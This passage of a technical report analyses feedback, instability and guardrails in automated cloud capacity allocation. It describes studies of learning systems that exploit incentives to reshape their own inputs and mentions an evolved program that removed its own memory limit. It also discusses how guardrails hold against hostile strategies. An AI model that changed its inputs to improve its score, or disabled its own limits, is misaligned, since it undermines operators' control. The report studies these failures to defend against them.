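Without that day, no method would have worked. *Information Limits of Multistage Inventory Control* (2026) proves this by comparing two kinds of demand that produce identical records. Suppose capacity has always been 100, every record reads 100, and demand could be as high as 140. Demand may have been 100 every day or 140 every day, and ten more years of the same records would not show which. If an idle server costs 1 and a missing one costs 9, the reservation with the smallest worst-case loss is 136. It costs 36 more than necessary whether demand is 100 or 140. In general, the worst-case expected loss is at least half the smaller of the two unit costs, multiplied by the width of the unseen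 range.

The operator therefore has to run extra capacity now and then to see demand it would otherwise miss. Kumar and Mouchtaki (2026), in *What is the Value of Censored Data?*, calculated how much of this is necessary. They measured regret, which is the expected cost of a reservation minus the cost of the best possible one, under the least favourable pattern of demand. With 50 past observations, replacing one censored observation with one made at full capacity reduced the worst-case regret of the Kaplan–Meier method by about 23.5%, and replacing five reduced it by about 61%. Without any full-capacity observations, the method stopped improving after a few tens of observations.

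Kumar and Mouchtaki also designed a better rule. With five full-capacity observations, its worst-case regret was only 5.3% above the lowest that any rule could achieve with all 50 demands fully visible. These are worst-case calculations for one setting, so the usual benefit may be smaller. But running 20 extra servers one evening in ten costs little and harms no users, unlike the Q-learning trials that removed servers just before a surge.

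Changing demand makes the problem harder because old experiments reveal little about new peaks. *Learning When to Restart* (2025) points out that censored records can't show the upper end of demand, which makes changes there difficult to detect. *Thompson Sampling for Repeated Newsvendor* (2025) studies how to balance the cost of larger orders against what they reveal while ordering continues. An operator with large existing records can instead use the method in *Optimal Feature-Based Newsvendor Policies under Censored Demand* (van der Haar, Willems and colleagues, 2026), which learns the best reservation directly from censored records in a single step, provided that the operator knows the past limits.

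### Forecasts that change behaviour

In many cases, users change how much they want in response to the forecast or to the decisions based on it, although this report has so far assumed that demand doesn't depend on what the allocator does. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Similarly, drivers take other roads in response to a traffic forecast.

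Suppose the operator of the web service publishes its forecast for 19:00 so that customers with flexible work can avoid a busy hour. Each additional server in the forecast reduces demand by half a server, and demand is 180 − 0.5 × forecast. If the forecast is 120, demand is also 120, and retraining on the result does not change the forecast. Perdomo and colleagues call this a *performatively stable* point, meaning that the model is the best one for the data that its own use produces.

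Whether retraining reaches that point depends on how strongly people respond. In the next table, the system starts with a forecast of 130 and retrains each day on the previous day's demand. In the strong case, each extra server in the forecast drives away 1.2 servers' worth of work, and the stable point is still 120. In the last column, the system uses the average demand of the past two days instead.

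| Day | Weak response (0.5) | Strong response (1.2) | Strong response, two-day average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| 2 | 115 | 108 | 108 |
| 3 | 122.5 | 134.4 | 121.2 |
| 4 | 118.8 | 102.7 | 126.5 |
| 5 | 120.6 | 140.7 | 115.4 |
| 6 | 119.7 | 95.1 | 118.9 |

Perdomo and colleagues prove when retraining converges. Let θ stand for the model's parameters and *D*(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using that model. Their condition uses three numbers:

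- **ε, the sensitivity:** when the parameters move by some distance, the data distribution moves by at most ε times that distance.
- **β, the smoothness:** the slope of the loss (the penalty for error) changes by at most β for each unit of change in the parameters or the data.
- **γ, the strong convexity:** the loss curves upwards by at least γ everywhere, so it has one clear minimum.

Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If

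ε < γ/β,

that factor is below 1 and the model converges to a single stable point. For a forecast of one number that minimises squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. In words, people's response must be smaller than the change in the forecast that caused it. This is why the forecasts settle in the weak case and swing further apart in the strong one.

If any of these conditions fails, retraining may still converge but is not guaranteed to, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) restates. Perdomo and colleagues give an extreme example in which the outcome is 1 when the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 for ever. Customers could cause a similar alternation if they all avoided whichever hour was forecast to be busy.

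Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) showed in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining on data from earlier models as well as the latest one can converge faster, and for a broader class of problems, than retraining on data from the latest model alone. The last column of the table shows a simple case, a two-day average, which works because successive errors fall on opposite sides of 120 and partly cancel. Averaging would not make the forecasts converge if each server forecast *raised* demand by 1.2 servers, because the errors would then all fall on the same side.

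A stable point can still leave demand unmet. If a service has a reputation for being full at 19:00, people who need it then may have stopped trying. A forecast of 100 servers would be accurate, and retraining would never change it. The operator would have to add capacity and see whether those people came back.

### Runaway feedback in police patrols

A prediction can also seem to confirm itself without changing anybody's behaviour. The best-known case is software that allocates police patrols according to recorded crime. Patrols record crime where they go, so the software sends more patrols to the same places. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) model this feedback as draws from an urn of coloured balls in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*.

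In an urn model of predictive policing, red balls represent area A and black balls represent area B. Each day somebody draws a ball and puts it back, and an officer patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. Even when both areas have the same crime rate, patrols need not settle at an equal split. The long-run share is random, and its probable range depends only on the starting number of balls of each colour.

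If patrols are allocated in proportion to the crimes earlier patrols recorded, and the crime rates are 10% in area A and 11% in area B, area B eventually gets all the patrols. With an even split, B produces 11 of every 21 new records, or 52.4%, so its share of patrols grows. At a 60% share of patrols, it produces 62.3% of new records. B's share of new records is always slightly higher than its share of patrols, so its share of patrols keeps rising. An accurate allocation would hold B at 52.4% of the patrols.

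Ensign and colleagues correct this by discarding records from each area in proportion to its share of patrols. If 90% of patrols go to area A, the software drops 90% of the crimes that officers find there and 10% of those they find in B. Area A gets nine times as many patrols as B, but a crime found in A is only a ninth as likely to be counted. The two effects cancel, so the urn settles at the true ratio of crime rates.

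They also ran simulations based on past crime records and estimated drug use in Oakland, California. Based on the estimated rates, 56.7% of the patrols split between the two areas with the most recorded incidents should have gone to the first. The uncorrected urn moved towards sending 100% there, while the corrected urn moved towards 56.7%. Giving half the weight to residents' reports, which don't depend on where patrols go, reduced the error but didn't remove it. In another simulation, using the commercial policing program PredPol, the uncorrected allocations varied wildly between runs. The corrected allocations were still noisy but varied around the right ratio.

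These results come from a model, not from measurements of a real police force. Ensign and colleagues assume that officers and residents record crime at its true rate, which they admit is generous, and their correction may fail if the records are inaccurate. The urn model also leaves out deterrence. If patrols reduced crime in an area, officers would later find less crime there, which would work against the runaway feedback.

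Other allocators can make the same mistake when the capacity they place somewhere limits the demand they can record there. Suppose a cloud provider divides new machines among regions according to the use it records in each. It can record only a little use in a region with few machines, so that region gets few new ones the following year. The provider could find out whether demand there is really low by dividing use by capacity, or by adding some machines in every region as an experiment.

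### Side effects and learned incentives

In the cases so far, the allocator changes demand or its records as a side effect. A self-optimising allocator might also learn to change demand because doing so improves its score. An example from Perdomo and colleagues shows how this incentive can arise. With numbers put into their formula, a coin has a 70% chance of landing heads when the forecast is 50%, and each 10 points added to the forecast raise that chance by one point. A forecast of 72.2% is stable because it makes the chance 72.2%. A forecast of 75% raises the chance only to 72.5%, so it is wrong by 2.5 points. Its average squared error is still slightly lower, because it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

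The same could happen with customers. Suppose the web service has steady customers who need 80 servers on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and erratic ones who need 20, with a standard deviation of about 19. Together they need 100, with a standard deviation of 20. If the erratic customers leave, the buffer for a cost ratio of 9 to 1 falls from 26 servers to 6, and the forecasts become about four times as accurate. An allocator that handles bursts of demand badly may drive those customers away by accident. An automatic search that rewards accurate forecasts may then keep the strategies that drive them away.

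In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) investigated when a learning system pursues opportunities to change its own inputs. They call such a change *auto-induced distributional shift*. An incentive is *hidden* if the system behaves as though it were absent, and *revealed* if the system would learn to act on it given enough training.

One test by Krueger and colleagues is a prediction problem with two random numbers, both of which average zero. The most accurate prediction for each is zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removes the randomness of the other in the next round, so a worse prediction now makes a better one possible later. Learners trained in the ordinary way almost never exploited this. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst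 fifth with altered copies of the best fifth. The measure of success stayed the same, but large populations often learned to exploit the effect.

Another test used a game in which a player who cooperates loses half a point now and gains one point in the next round. The designers set the learners' discount factor to zero so that they would ignore future rewards and never cooperate. In three of five runs, a plain Q-learning system cooperated 80–90% of the time anyway. It usually repeated its previous choice, so its estimates credited the current choice with the benefit of the earlier one. An operator therefore can't rule out the problem by setting the discount factor to zero.

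Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service that learns what its users will click. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster than with ordinary training, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, just one type of user usually remained. Only learners with more than 60% accuracy caused this extra change. Those with lower accuracy caused less change than ordinary training did.

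As a remedy, they tried moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that it could not profit from changes it had made. This reduced the bad behaviour in the two small tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, although learners in some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The remedy didn't work in the simulated news service.

All these environments were artificial, and their designers gave the systems a way to change their inputs. The experiments show that the way a system selects its strategies can reveal an incentive, but they provide no evidence that a cloud allocator has learned to drive customers away. The risk looks highest when a search keeps or discards strategies according to their long-run results on live users. Replaying recorded traffic, as Autopoiesis does, largely removes the incentive, because no strategy can change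 past demand. But a replay also can't show how real users would respond, so an operator who relies on it will miss the side effects.

### Oscillation from delay and overcorrection

Capacity can swing widely even if demand is constant and the records are complete. Suppose the web service needs exactly 100 servers and has 80. In each round the allocator measures the shortage and corrects a fraction *g* of it, but its measurements are one round old:

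servers next round = servers now + *g* × (100 − servers one round ago).

| Round | *g* = 0.25 | *g* = 0.6 | *g* = 1 | *g* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 85 | 92 | 100 | 104 |
| 3 | 90 | 104 | 120 | 128 |
| 4 | 94 | 109 | 120 | 123 |
| 5 | 96 | 106 | 100 | 90 |
| 6 | 98 | 101 | 80 | 62 |
| 7 | 99 | 97 | 80 | 74 |

An allocator that corrects the whole shortage (*g* = 1) reaches 100 in round 2, but then acts on the old reading of 80 and adds 20 more. It keeps swinging between 80 and 120 indefinitely. Correcting 60% of the shortage overshoots and then settles, correcting 25% never overshoots, and correcting 120% makes each swing larger than the last. With up-to-date measurements, full correction would have reached 100 in one round and stayed there, so the delay causes the swings as much as the size of the correction does. Counting servers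 that are already on order removes part of the delay.

The smaller step also slows the response to a real surge. With *g* = 0.25, the service is still 6 servers short in round 4. A forecast can give the allocator time to adjust gradually, but one that changes every few minutes would add swings of its own.

Kumar, Verma and Buyya (2026), in *Stability-Aware Proactive Autoscaling Using a Double Deep Q-Network in Cloud Computing Environments*, designed an autoscaler around this problem. Its learned part is a deep Q-network variant that uses one network to choose an action and another to estimate that action's value, because a single network tends to overestimate the value of the action it chooses. A separate fixed rule estimates how many copies of the program the predicted load needs, and once a minute another fixed rule moves the number of copies 60% of the way towards that target. If 80 are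 running and the target is 140, the next three steps are roughly 116, 130 and 136.

Kumar and colleagues tested the autoscaler on records of 5,000 jobs, simulating seven machines in a Google Colab notebook rather than using a live cluster. The autoscaler changed the number of copies 2,488 times and caused 1,246 restarts, which they report as fewer than the alternatives they tried. The service missed its four-second target for 11.81% of requests, a rate few operators would accept for a web service.

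The paper's reward formula includes processor use and missed targets but not the number of changes. The steadier behaviour is therefore probably due in large part to the fixed 60% rule, which needs no learning. If so, an operator could add a similar rule to an existing autoscaler.

### Controllers that react to one another

Two controllers can each be stable alone but unstable together, so testing them separately would not reveal the problem. Suppose two autoscalers manage the same service with up-to-date measurements, and each corrects the whole shortage or excess every round. If the service has 80 servers and needs 100, either autoscaler alone would fix the shortage in one round. Together, both measure a shortage of 20 and add 20 servers, so the service has 120. Both then remove 20, returning it to 80. With three such controllers, the swings would grow. If *n* controllers each correct a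 fraction *g* of the error, the error is multiplied by 1 − *ng* each round, so it shrinks only if *ng* is between 0 and 2.

Sharing a forecast can have a similar effect. Suppose a hundred companies use the same service to find the cheapest hour for their overnight computing, and it recommends 02:00. They all move their work there, making it the busiest hour of the night. The service then recommends 03:00, and they all move again. Each company's share of the load is tiny, so none of them would notice anything wrong in its own tests. The sensitivity ε depends on how many users follow the forecast, so a forecaster that was stable with ten customers may become unstable as it gains more. The forecaster could avoid this by spreading customers over several hours.

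### Overload that outlasts its trigger

The swings described above happen around a workable level, but a service can also get stuck in overload. Engineers call this a *metastable failure*. A trigger, such as a surge or a brief loss of capacity, overloads the service, and a *sustaining effect* keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone.

Retries are the usual example. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) describes a service that can handle 300 requests a second and receives 280. A short fault slows it down, so users' programs stop waiting and send each request again. The load doubles to 560 requests a second and stays there after the fault ends, because the service is still too slow to answer in time. The machines are fully busy, but much of their work goes into requests whose senders have given up. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) gives a single-server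 example in which useful work stays close to zero long after the original problem has disappeared.

The overload continues even when original traffic returns to its normal level, because every original request brings a retry. To recover, the operator would have to cut original traffic below 150 requests a second, although the service handled 280 without trouble an hour earlier. Stopping the retries would also work, as would temporarily adding enough capacity to serve all 560 requests a second. Brooker (2021) quotes Bronson and colleagues' argument that engineers should treat the loop that sustains the overload as the root cause. Many triggers can lead to the same overload, so removing one of them prevents little.

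Metastable failures fall into four classes, because the trigger and the sustaining effect can each either add work or reduce capacity. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) attributes this classification to earlier research. When a surge causes retries, both the trigger and the sustaining effect add work. When a surge empties a cache, so that every request takes longer to answer, the trigger adds work and the sustaining effect reduces capacity.

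Such failures are rare but serious. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) surveyed public incident reports. According to conference slides by Huang (2022), the survey covered more than 600 reports and identified 21 metastable failures, most commonly lasting between 4 and 10 hours. Retries helped sustain more than half. About 45% of the triggers were engineers' errors and about 35% were surges in load. Companies choose which incidents to publish, so these figures don't give the true frequency.

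Metastable failures affect how much capacity should be reserved. The quantile rule assigns a penalty to each minute of shortage and assumes that the shortage ends when demand falls back. If a five-minute shortage has even a small chance of turning into a six-hour outage, being a server short is much more harmful than it appears on an ordinary day. An allocator that cuts spare capacity because many months have been quiet may be removing the margin that was preventing such an outage.

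Retries also inflate recorded demand. If the allocator counts every refused request to find hidden demand, it will record 560 requests a second when users wanted 280, and may reserve twice the necessary capacity the next evening. If each request kept the same identifier when a program resent it, the allocator could count it only once.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, continued for many hours after engineers had repaired the original fault. Ordinary automation, rather than a learning system, caused the outage. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes programs that update addresses, start machines and check their health, and it mentions no learned strategy or demand forecast among the causes.

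| Pacific time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 23:48 | DynamoDB, a database that many AWS services depend on, loses its main network address in northern Virginia |
| 02:25 | Engineers finish restoring the address, but AWS's system for starting new virtual machines remains stuck |
| 04:14 | Engineers limit incoming work and begin restarting parts of that system |
| 05:28 | New machines begin to start again, but many lack working network connections |
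| 09:36 | Engineers switch off an automatic response that is taking healthy capacity out of service |
| 13:50 | AWS's virtual-machine service recovers fully |
| 14:20 | The event ends |

The trigger was a timing error. One program wrote plans for directing traffic to the database, and three copies of another program applied them. One copy checked at the start that its plan was newer than the last one applied, but it ran so late that the check was out of date and it overwrote a newer plan with an old one. Another copy then deleted this old plan while clearing out others, which left the database's address empty. The automation could not repair this, so engineers had to fix it by hand.

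That took a little over two and a half hours, and the remaining twelve were due to its after-effects. The system that starts virtual machines needs a current lease, a kind of temporary registration, for each physical server. During the database outage the leases expired. Afterwards the system tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and it fits the definition of a metastable failure. The engineers had no established procedure for it, but they recovered the system by limiting new work and restarting machines to clear the queues.

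Another loop involved several controllers. New machines went into service before their network settings arrived, so they failed health checks although nothing was wrong with them. The system removed machines when they failed a check and restored them when they passed the next one. These repeated changes overloaded the health checker and delayed its results, which triggered an automatic response that removed still more capacity. Each step would have been sensible if the machines had been broken. Turning off the automatic response brought the healthy machines back.

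AWS announced changes afterwards, including a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove in this way, a test of how the launch system recovers, and controls that slow incoming work when a queue grows long. It also switched off the address automation worldwide until engineers had fixed the timing error.

The outage shows that an anticipatory allocator also faces a risk that demand forecasts leave out, which is a delay in getting new servers. In the running example, a server normally starts in five minutes, but on that morning an order for new servers might have taken many hours. Virtual machines already running before the outage stayed healthy. Therefore, however good the forecast, a customer that had reserved its morning capacity the previous evening depended less on the broken launch system than one that planned to order it at 07:55 for 08:00.

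## Limits that the strategy cannot override

After its October 2025 outage, AWS announced a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove when machines fail health checks. A health check can still be wrong, but the limit restricts the damage it can do. This is an example of a *guardrail*, a limit on allocations enforced by a component that the strategy cannot change or overrule.

Operators also use penalties, alarms and fallbacks, and people often call all of these guardrails. Suppose a faulty forecast leads the strategy for the web service to order 400 servers when demand requires only 100.

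| Device | What happens to the order for 400 servers |
|---|---|
| Penalty for idle servers in the objective | It goes through, and the strategy's score falls afterwards |
| Alarm above 200 servers | It goes through, and an engineer gets a message |
| Guardrail at 200 servers | The service gets 200 |
| Fallback | A simple reactive rule replaces the strategy and orders about 100 |

The penalty does little when the forecast is wrong, because the strategy uses that same forecast to calculate the expected penalty. If a missing server costs nine times as much as an idle one and the forecast is 400, the strategy will treat ordering 400 as worthwhile even if far fewer are needed. The guardrail limits the waste immediately, but the faulty strategy keeps running. A fallback replaces the learned strategy only after an engineer or an automatic check judges that strategy unreliable.

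Researchers use "guardrail" more loosely. *An SLO Driven and Cost-Aware Autoscaling Framework for Kubernetes* (2025) describes "cost-aware guardrails" that favour the cheaper of two acceptable actions, which is a preference rather than a limit. Saxena, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies*, define a guardrail as a property to monitor plus a corrective action. Their four actions are to log the violation, switch to a known safe rule, retrain the model, and demote or stop other tasks. In this report's terms, logging is an alarm and switching is a fallback. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) comes closest to the strict meaning. It describes constraints that a platform imposes and programs cannot override, including Kubernetes checks that reject a request before the system creates anything.

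### The main kinds of limit

**Floors and ceilings** are the simplest. The web service might never run fewer than 80 servers or more than 200, whatever the forecast.

**Limits on the rate of change** give people time to notice a mistake. *ARBITER* (2026), a controller for Kubernetes, lets each action add at most one copy of a program or a tenth of a processor. It also records the previous settings and restores them if a warning condition occurs soon afterwards. Such limits can cause shortages in a real surge. If demand on the web service climbs by eight servers a minute but the allocator can add only five a minute, starting at 19:00, the evening surge leaves the service 60 server-minutes short even with a perfect forecast. Where shortages do more harm than waste, it makes sense to limit decreases more tightly than increases.

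**Protected classes** are users or services that the strategy may not cut. *Autonomy in Check* (2026) describes a governor for a security system that can restrict network traffic. The governor blocks any restriction on critical traffic unless there is an explicit exemption, reserves a minimum bandwidth for protected services, and enforces a waiting time between actions on the same part of the network.

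**Checks on data and forecasts** stop the strategy from acting on bad information. The allocator can reject a reading outside the possible range or a forecast that is an hour old. Saxena and colleagues add subtler checks, such as whether current inputs resemble the training data and whether a small change in the input causes a large change in the decision.

**An off switch** should work for an engineer who knows nothing about the model, and it should leave the service in a defined state. If a strategy has wrongly cut the web service to 60 servers, stopping the strategy leaves only those 60 running. A better switch would restore, say, 150 servers and hand control to the reactive rule. The switch also can't depend on the system it switches off. During a Google outage in December 2020, which began with an automatic quota system, some of the technicians' internal tools failed too, according to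 IT World Canada.

Switches also need somebody to use them. According to Google's report on a later incident, which Ventrata reposted, a quota feature added in May 2025 came with a "red-button" to turn it off. The new code still failed in service, since a switch can only shorten a failure that has already started.

### SOL at Microsoft

Microsoft's Azure cloud runs small management programs, called agents, on every server. Wang, Berger and colleagues (2022) counted 77 of them and judged that 35% could benefit from learning on the server itself. Some of these would have to learn from demand that changes within milliseconds, so nobody could check the finished model before it affected customers. Their framework, SOL, requires developers to write safeguards along with the learning code.

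It runs each agent as two separate loops. One collects data, updates the model and makes predictions, and the other carries out actions. If the model is slow or stuck, the second loop keeps running without it. There are four safeguards:

- **Bad data:** the agent checks every reading and discards invalid ones before the model can learn from them.
- **Poor accuracy:** the agent tests the model regularly. While the model is failing, SOL withholds its predictions and substitutes a cautious default. The model continues to learn, so it can recover.
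- **Delay:** every prediction has an expiry time. If no fresh one arrives in time, the agent takes a safe action.
- **Harm to the server or its users:** a separate check looks at results, such as how long customers' programs wait for a processor, without considering the model at all. If the results are bad, the agent stops and undoes what it can.

The best-known test used an agent that sets processor speed, using Q-learning once a second to pick 1.5, 1.9 or 2.3 gigahertz. Running a processor faster than normal, or overclocking it, helps some programs but uses much more power. Wang and colleagues broke the model so that it always picked the highest speed. On a program that spends its time waiting for a disk, and so gains nothing from a faster processor, power draw rose by 268%. With the accuracy check, it rose by 18%. Part of that remaining increase is probably because the check averages results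 over ten seconds, so a broken model can waste some power before the average falls far enough.

They also injected other failures, including some in an agent that lends a customer's idle processor cores to other work.

| Failure | Effect without the safeguard | Effect with it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of speed-agent readings invalid | 17% lower performance | No loss |
| Speed model always picks the maximum | 268% more power | 18% more power |
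| Speed prediction 30 seconds late | 36% more power | 3% more power |
| Lending agent learns from periods when every available core was busy | Slowest responses up to 40% slower | Well under 10% slower |

The last failure is another case of the hidden-demand problem, and the safeguard is to discard readings from periods when demand was hidden. This also discards evidence of high demand, but the safeguard was enough in this test.

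A third agent, which moves rarely used data to slower memory, shows why checking results isn't enough. On a deliberately difficult workload, it met its target 66% of the time without safeguards and 90% with all of them. With only the check on results, it sometimes took several minutes to recover, because that check reacts after users are affected. The accuracy check prevented one such episode by withholding the bad predictions.

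SOL also requires a clean-up function that stops an agent and returns the server to a normal state. The function works even if the agent has crashed, and running it twice does no harm. An engineer can use it as an off switch without knowing how the agent works.

All these tests ran on a single server, and the researchers chose failures that the safeguards were designed to catch. The results therefore show that the safeguards work as intended, but they don't measure how many real failures the safeguards would miss. Saxena and colleagues object that SOL ties its checks to individual agents, so it has difficulty with problems that several agents cause together. They add that developers have to write the checks, which takes considerable effort. A developer who misunderstands the risk will presumably write a bad check.

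### HELIOS and its five rules

*HELIOS* (Ding and Wang, 2026) puts guardrails around programs written by a language model. The system decides every five minutes where to run 200 services across the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It can rent ordinary machines or *spot* machines, which cost up to 89% less but which the provider may take back at any time. About 30% of the services are premium, and the objective counts five minutes of downtime as $5 for a premium service and $0.50 for a standard one.

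The language model works offline. Over five rounds it wrote 19 candidate programs, a simulator scored them, and only the winner goes on to make decisions. Whatever program is running, a separate layer enforces five rules:

1. A machine may accept a service only if it has room for the service's current demand and its reservation, which is set near its usual peak.
2. Premium services never run on spot machines.
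3. At most 5% of services may move in one five-minute step.
4. A service must stay put for at least six steps before it moves, and then wait six more before moving again.
5. The layer drops any proposal that breaks these rules or replaces it with the nearest permitted one. If the program crashes, the layer treats this as no proposal.

Ding and Wang claim that the main limits hold for every possible program, even a hostile one. In their proof, the program only ranks options that the layer has already filtered. The layer never lists spot machines for a premium service, so the program cannot choose one. The layer also counts the moves itself and stops at the limit, however urgent the program rates the next one.

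They also claim that every step finishes, but their proof sketch doesn't establish this because it relies on catching errors, and a program stuck in an endless loop never raises one. A time limit on each call would solve this problem.

### The HELIOS stress test

The case for the rules comes from a simulation in which Ding and Wang raised the risk of losing spot machines. Each cell covers three days.

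| Risk of losing a spot machine | Cost with rules | Premium violations with rules | Cost without rules | Premium violations without rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | $731 | 0.17% | $219 | 0.18% |
| 4 times normal | $691 | 0.17% | $146 | 0.16% |
| 10 times normal | $1,412 | 0.17% | $825 | 97.68% |

Under ordinary conditions, removing the rules cuts costs by 70% and does almost no visible harm. Ding and Wang remark that this is how people come to justify removing such limits. But at ten times the normal risk, premium services without the rules were down 97–98% of the time.

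Lost machines alone can't explain that. Even at ten times the normal risk of interruption, a typical Azure spot machine lasts about 17 hours, and recovering from its loss takes about ten minutes, so downtime would be roughly 1%. Ding and Wang attribute the rest to services moving constantly, and the winning program's code suggests why they moved. Its rule for leaving a machine adds the risk of interruption to the price. At ten times the normal risk, this raises the calculated price of an Azure spot processor to 5.4 cents an hour, compared with 4.2 cents for an ordinary one, so the program moves the service off. But its rule for placing premium services uses only the listed price, about half a cent, so the program puts the service on another spot machine and the cycle repeats.

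This flaw was harmless while the rules kept premium services off spot machines, so the search didn't select against it. The test therefore shows that it is dangerous to remove guardrails from a program that evolved with them, which is a useful warning to anybody tempted by the 70% saving. It is weaker evidence of how a program evolved without guardrails would have behaved. Ding and Wang also removed all the rules together, so the test can't show which of them mattered most.

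### What the HELIOS rules still allowed

One early candidate program tried to save money by emptying lightly used machines. Reservations were set so cautiously that nearly every machine looked lightly used, so the program kept moving services. With all five rules in force, it made 2,052 moves, and 61% of service time violated the objective's standards, according to the main account.

That figure came partly from an error in the simulator, which did not enforce the limit on machine capacity when several services were being moved to the same machine. After Ding and Wang fixed the error, the same program made 4,142 moves and had a violation rate of 7.47%, which is much better than 61% but still around 19 times the rate of the best candidate in that round.

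Moves that the rules permit account for almost all of the corrected figure. Each move takes a service down for two steps, so 4,142 moves over a two-day run of 576 steps cause 8,284 service-steps of downtime, or 7.2% of the total. The rules would have allowed even more downtime, because ten of the 200 services may move in every step. A program could therefore keep 20 services, or 10% of the fleet, down for as long as it ran.

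Ding and Wang say that the guardrails turned this program into a survivable failure. That is true for the search, which discarded the program after it got a terrible score. In a live service, the same failure would have harmed customers. Here the offline test protected them, and the guardrails kept the failure small enough to measure.

### An action shield for prices and capacity

An *action shield* checks each action that a learning system proposes and replaces unsafe ones. This makes trial and error less dangerous, since the system can explore only within the limits. *A Stackelberg Game Framework with Drainability Guardrails for Pricing and Scaling* (Yan, Yorulmaz and colleagues, 2026) presents a shield built for a simulated cloud provider that sets both the price and the number of GPUs.

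Their guardrail addresses a particular danger. When a queue grows, customers in a hurry leave, but others don't mind waiting and keep sending work. If those patient customers alone send more than the GPUs can process, the queue grows for ever. The shield therefore requires

demand from patient customers ≤ 95% of capacity.

With the parameters in the study, patient customers send 5.6/*P* − 0.5 units of work per step at price *P*. Each GPU processes 0.8 units per step, so two GPUs can process 1.6. At a price of 2, patient customers send 2.3 units, so the queue grows by at least 0.7 every step. The lowest price that meets the 95% limit is about 2.8. If the learner proposes 2, the shield raises the price to 2.8 and leaves the capacity target unchanged. If no permitted price is high enough, the shield orders the maximum price and the maximum capacity as an emergency measure, without a guarantee.

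Yan and colleagues trained two Q-learning systems for 8,000 episodes each, one with the shield and one without. The shield reduced unsafe steps to zero and greatly reduced the number of times the queue reached its upper limit. Because an unsafe step is defined as one that breaks the shield's own rule, the returns are better evidence of the shield's benefit than the zero. They averaged 339.04 in evaluation with the shield and 30.64 without it. The shield therefore improved results as well as safety, probably because the learner spent less time in situations it could not recover from.

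Once only patient customers remain, the queue is guaranteed to shrink, but with two GPUs the guaranteed fall is only 0.08 units per step. The guarantee also assumes that demand follows the model exactly, without random variation. Saxena and colleagues object more generally that shielding often needs a model of the system, and any such model is an approximation, so operators have to monitor the real system anyway.

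### Whether a bounded strategy needs to be trusted

Guardrails seem to offer a way round the difficulty of understanding learned strategies. If nothing the strategy can do would cause serious harm, perhaps nobody needs to know how it works. The argument has four premises:

1. The limits cover the harms that matter.
2. The measurements that the limits rely on are true.
3. The strategy cannot alter the limits.
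4. Serious harm cannot build up from permitted steps.

Limits protect only what they cover. Suppose the web service must always run between 80 and 200 servers and may change the number only slowly. A strategy can stay within both limits and still reject the slowest 1% of requests to improve average latency. The GPU shield has a similar gap. It protects the queue by raising the price, but no rule protects the most price-sensitive customers, who in the model send 74% less work when the price rises from 2.8 to 6.

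Operators can limit results instead of actions, for example by forbidding the allocator to refuse more than 0.1% of any customer's requests. Such a rule guards against many causes of refusal, including ones nobody has thought of. However, *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) proves, for a formal model of such safeguards, that they can block only events the system controls and use only information it observes. A limit can therefore block refusals, which the allocator controls, but it can't stop demand from exceeding the capacity of all the operator's servers.

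Safety checks can fail to catch wrong measurements, as happened in Google's outage of December 2020, although no learned strategy was involved. Google was moving the service that identifies its users to a new quota system. According to SecurityWeek, parts of the old system remained and wrongly reported that the service was using nothing. When a grace period ended on 14 December, the automatic system cut the service's quota. Its database could no longer save changes, and within minutes people could not log in. Google had safety checks against unintended quota changes, but said in a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2020) that they did not cover a single service with zero reported load.

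The GPU shield depends on measurements too. In one test, Yan and colleagues tripled the demand parameters for 30 steps, and the shielded system coped well, but they gave the shield the new parameters immediately. With the old ones, it would have allowed a price of 2.8 for two GPUs, even though patient customers sent about 5.5 units of work per step and the GPUs could process only 1.6.

Operators can reduce this risk by comparing independent measurements, or by using limits that don't depend on measuring demand. If an automatic system may cut a quota by at most 10% a day, a service using 80% of its quota will not run short until the third day, however wrong the usage reports are. That leaves time to correct the mistake if an alarm alerts someone to it. Google's grace period also left time, from October to December, but nobody used it to correct the mistake.

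*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) contrasts a daily cap on payments, which software can check exactly, with a ban on sending out private information, which depends on a judgement about what counts as private that may be wrong. Most limits on allocation are like the payment cap, and so are easier to check.

**Independence.** A strategy that can change its own limits may remove them, as an evolved program did with its memory limit in the experiments of Cheng and colleagues. Separating the two is a familiar engineering task. The limits can run in another process, under an account that the strategy has no permission to change. In *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents*, Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) propose restricting AI agents through access privileges and checks against formal policies while keeping the ordinary human controls available, but they have not tested the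 design.

A strategy may also shift a limit without touching its code. Suppose the ceiling is twice last week's average number of servers. A strategy that always orders the maximum goes from 100 servers to 200, then 400, then 800. The remedy is to use a fixed number, or one calculated from data that the allocator doesn't influence, and to let only people change it. (Which people is a question for the operator's governance.)

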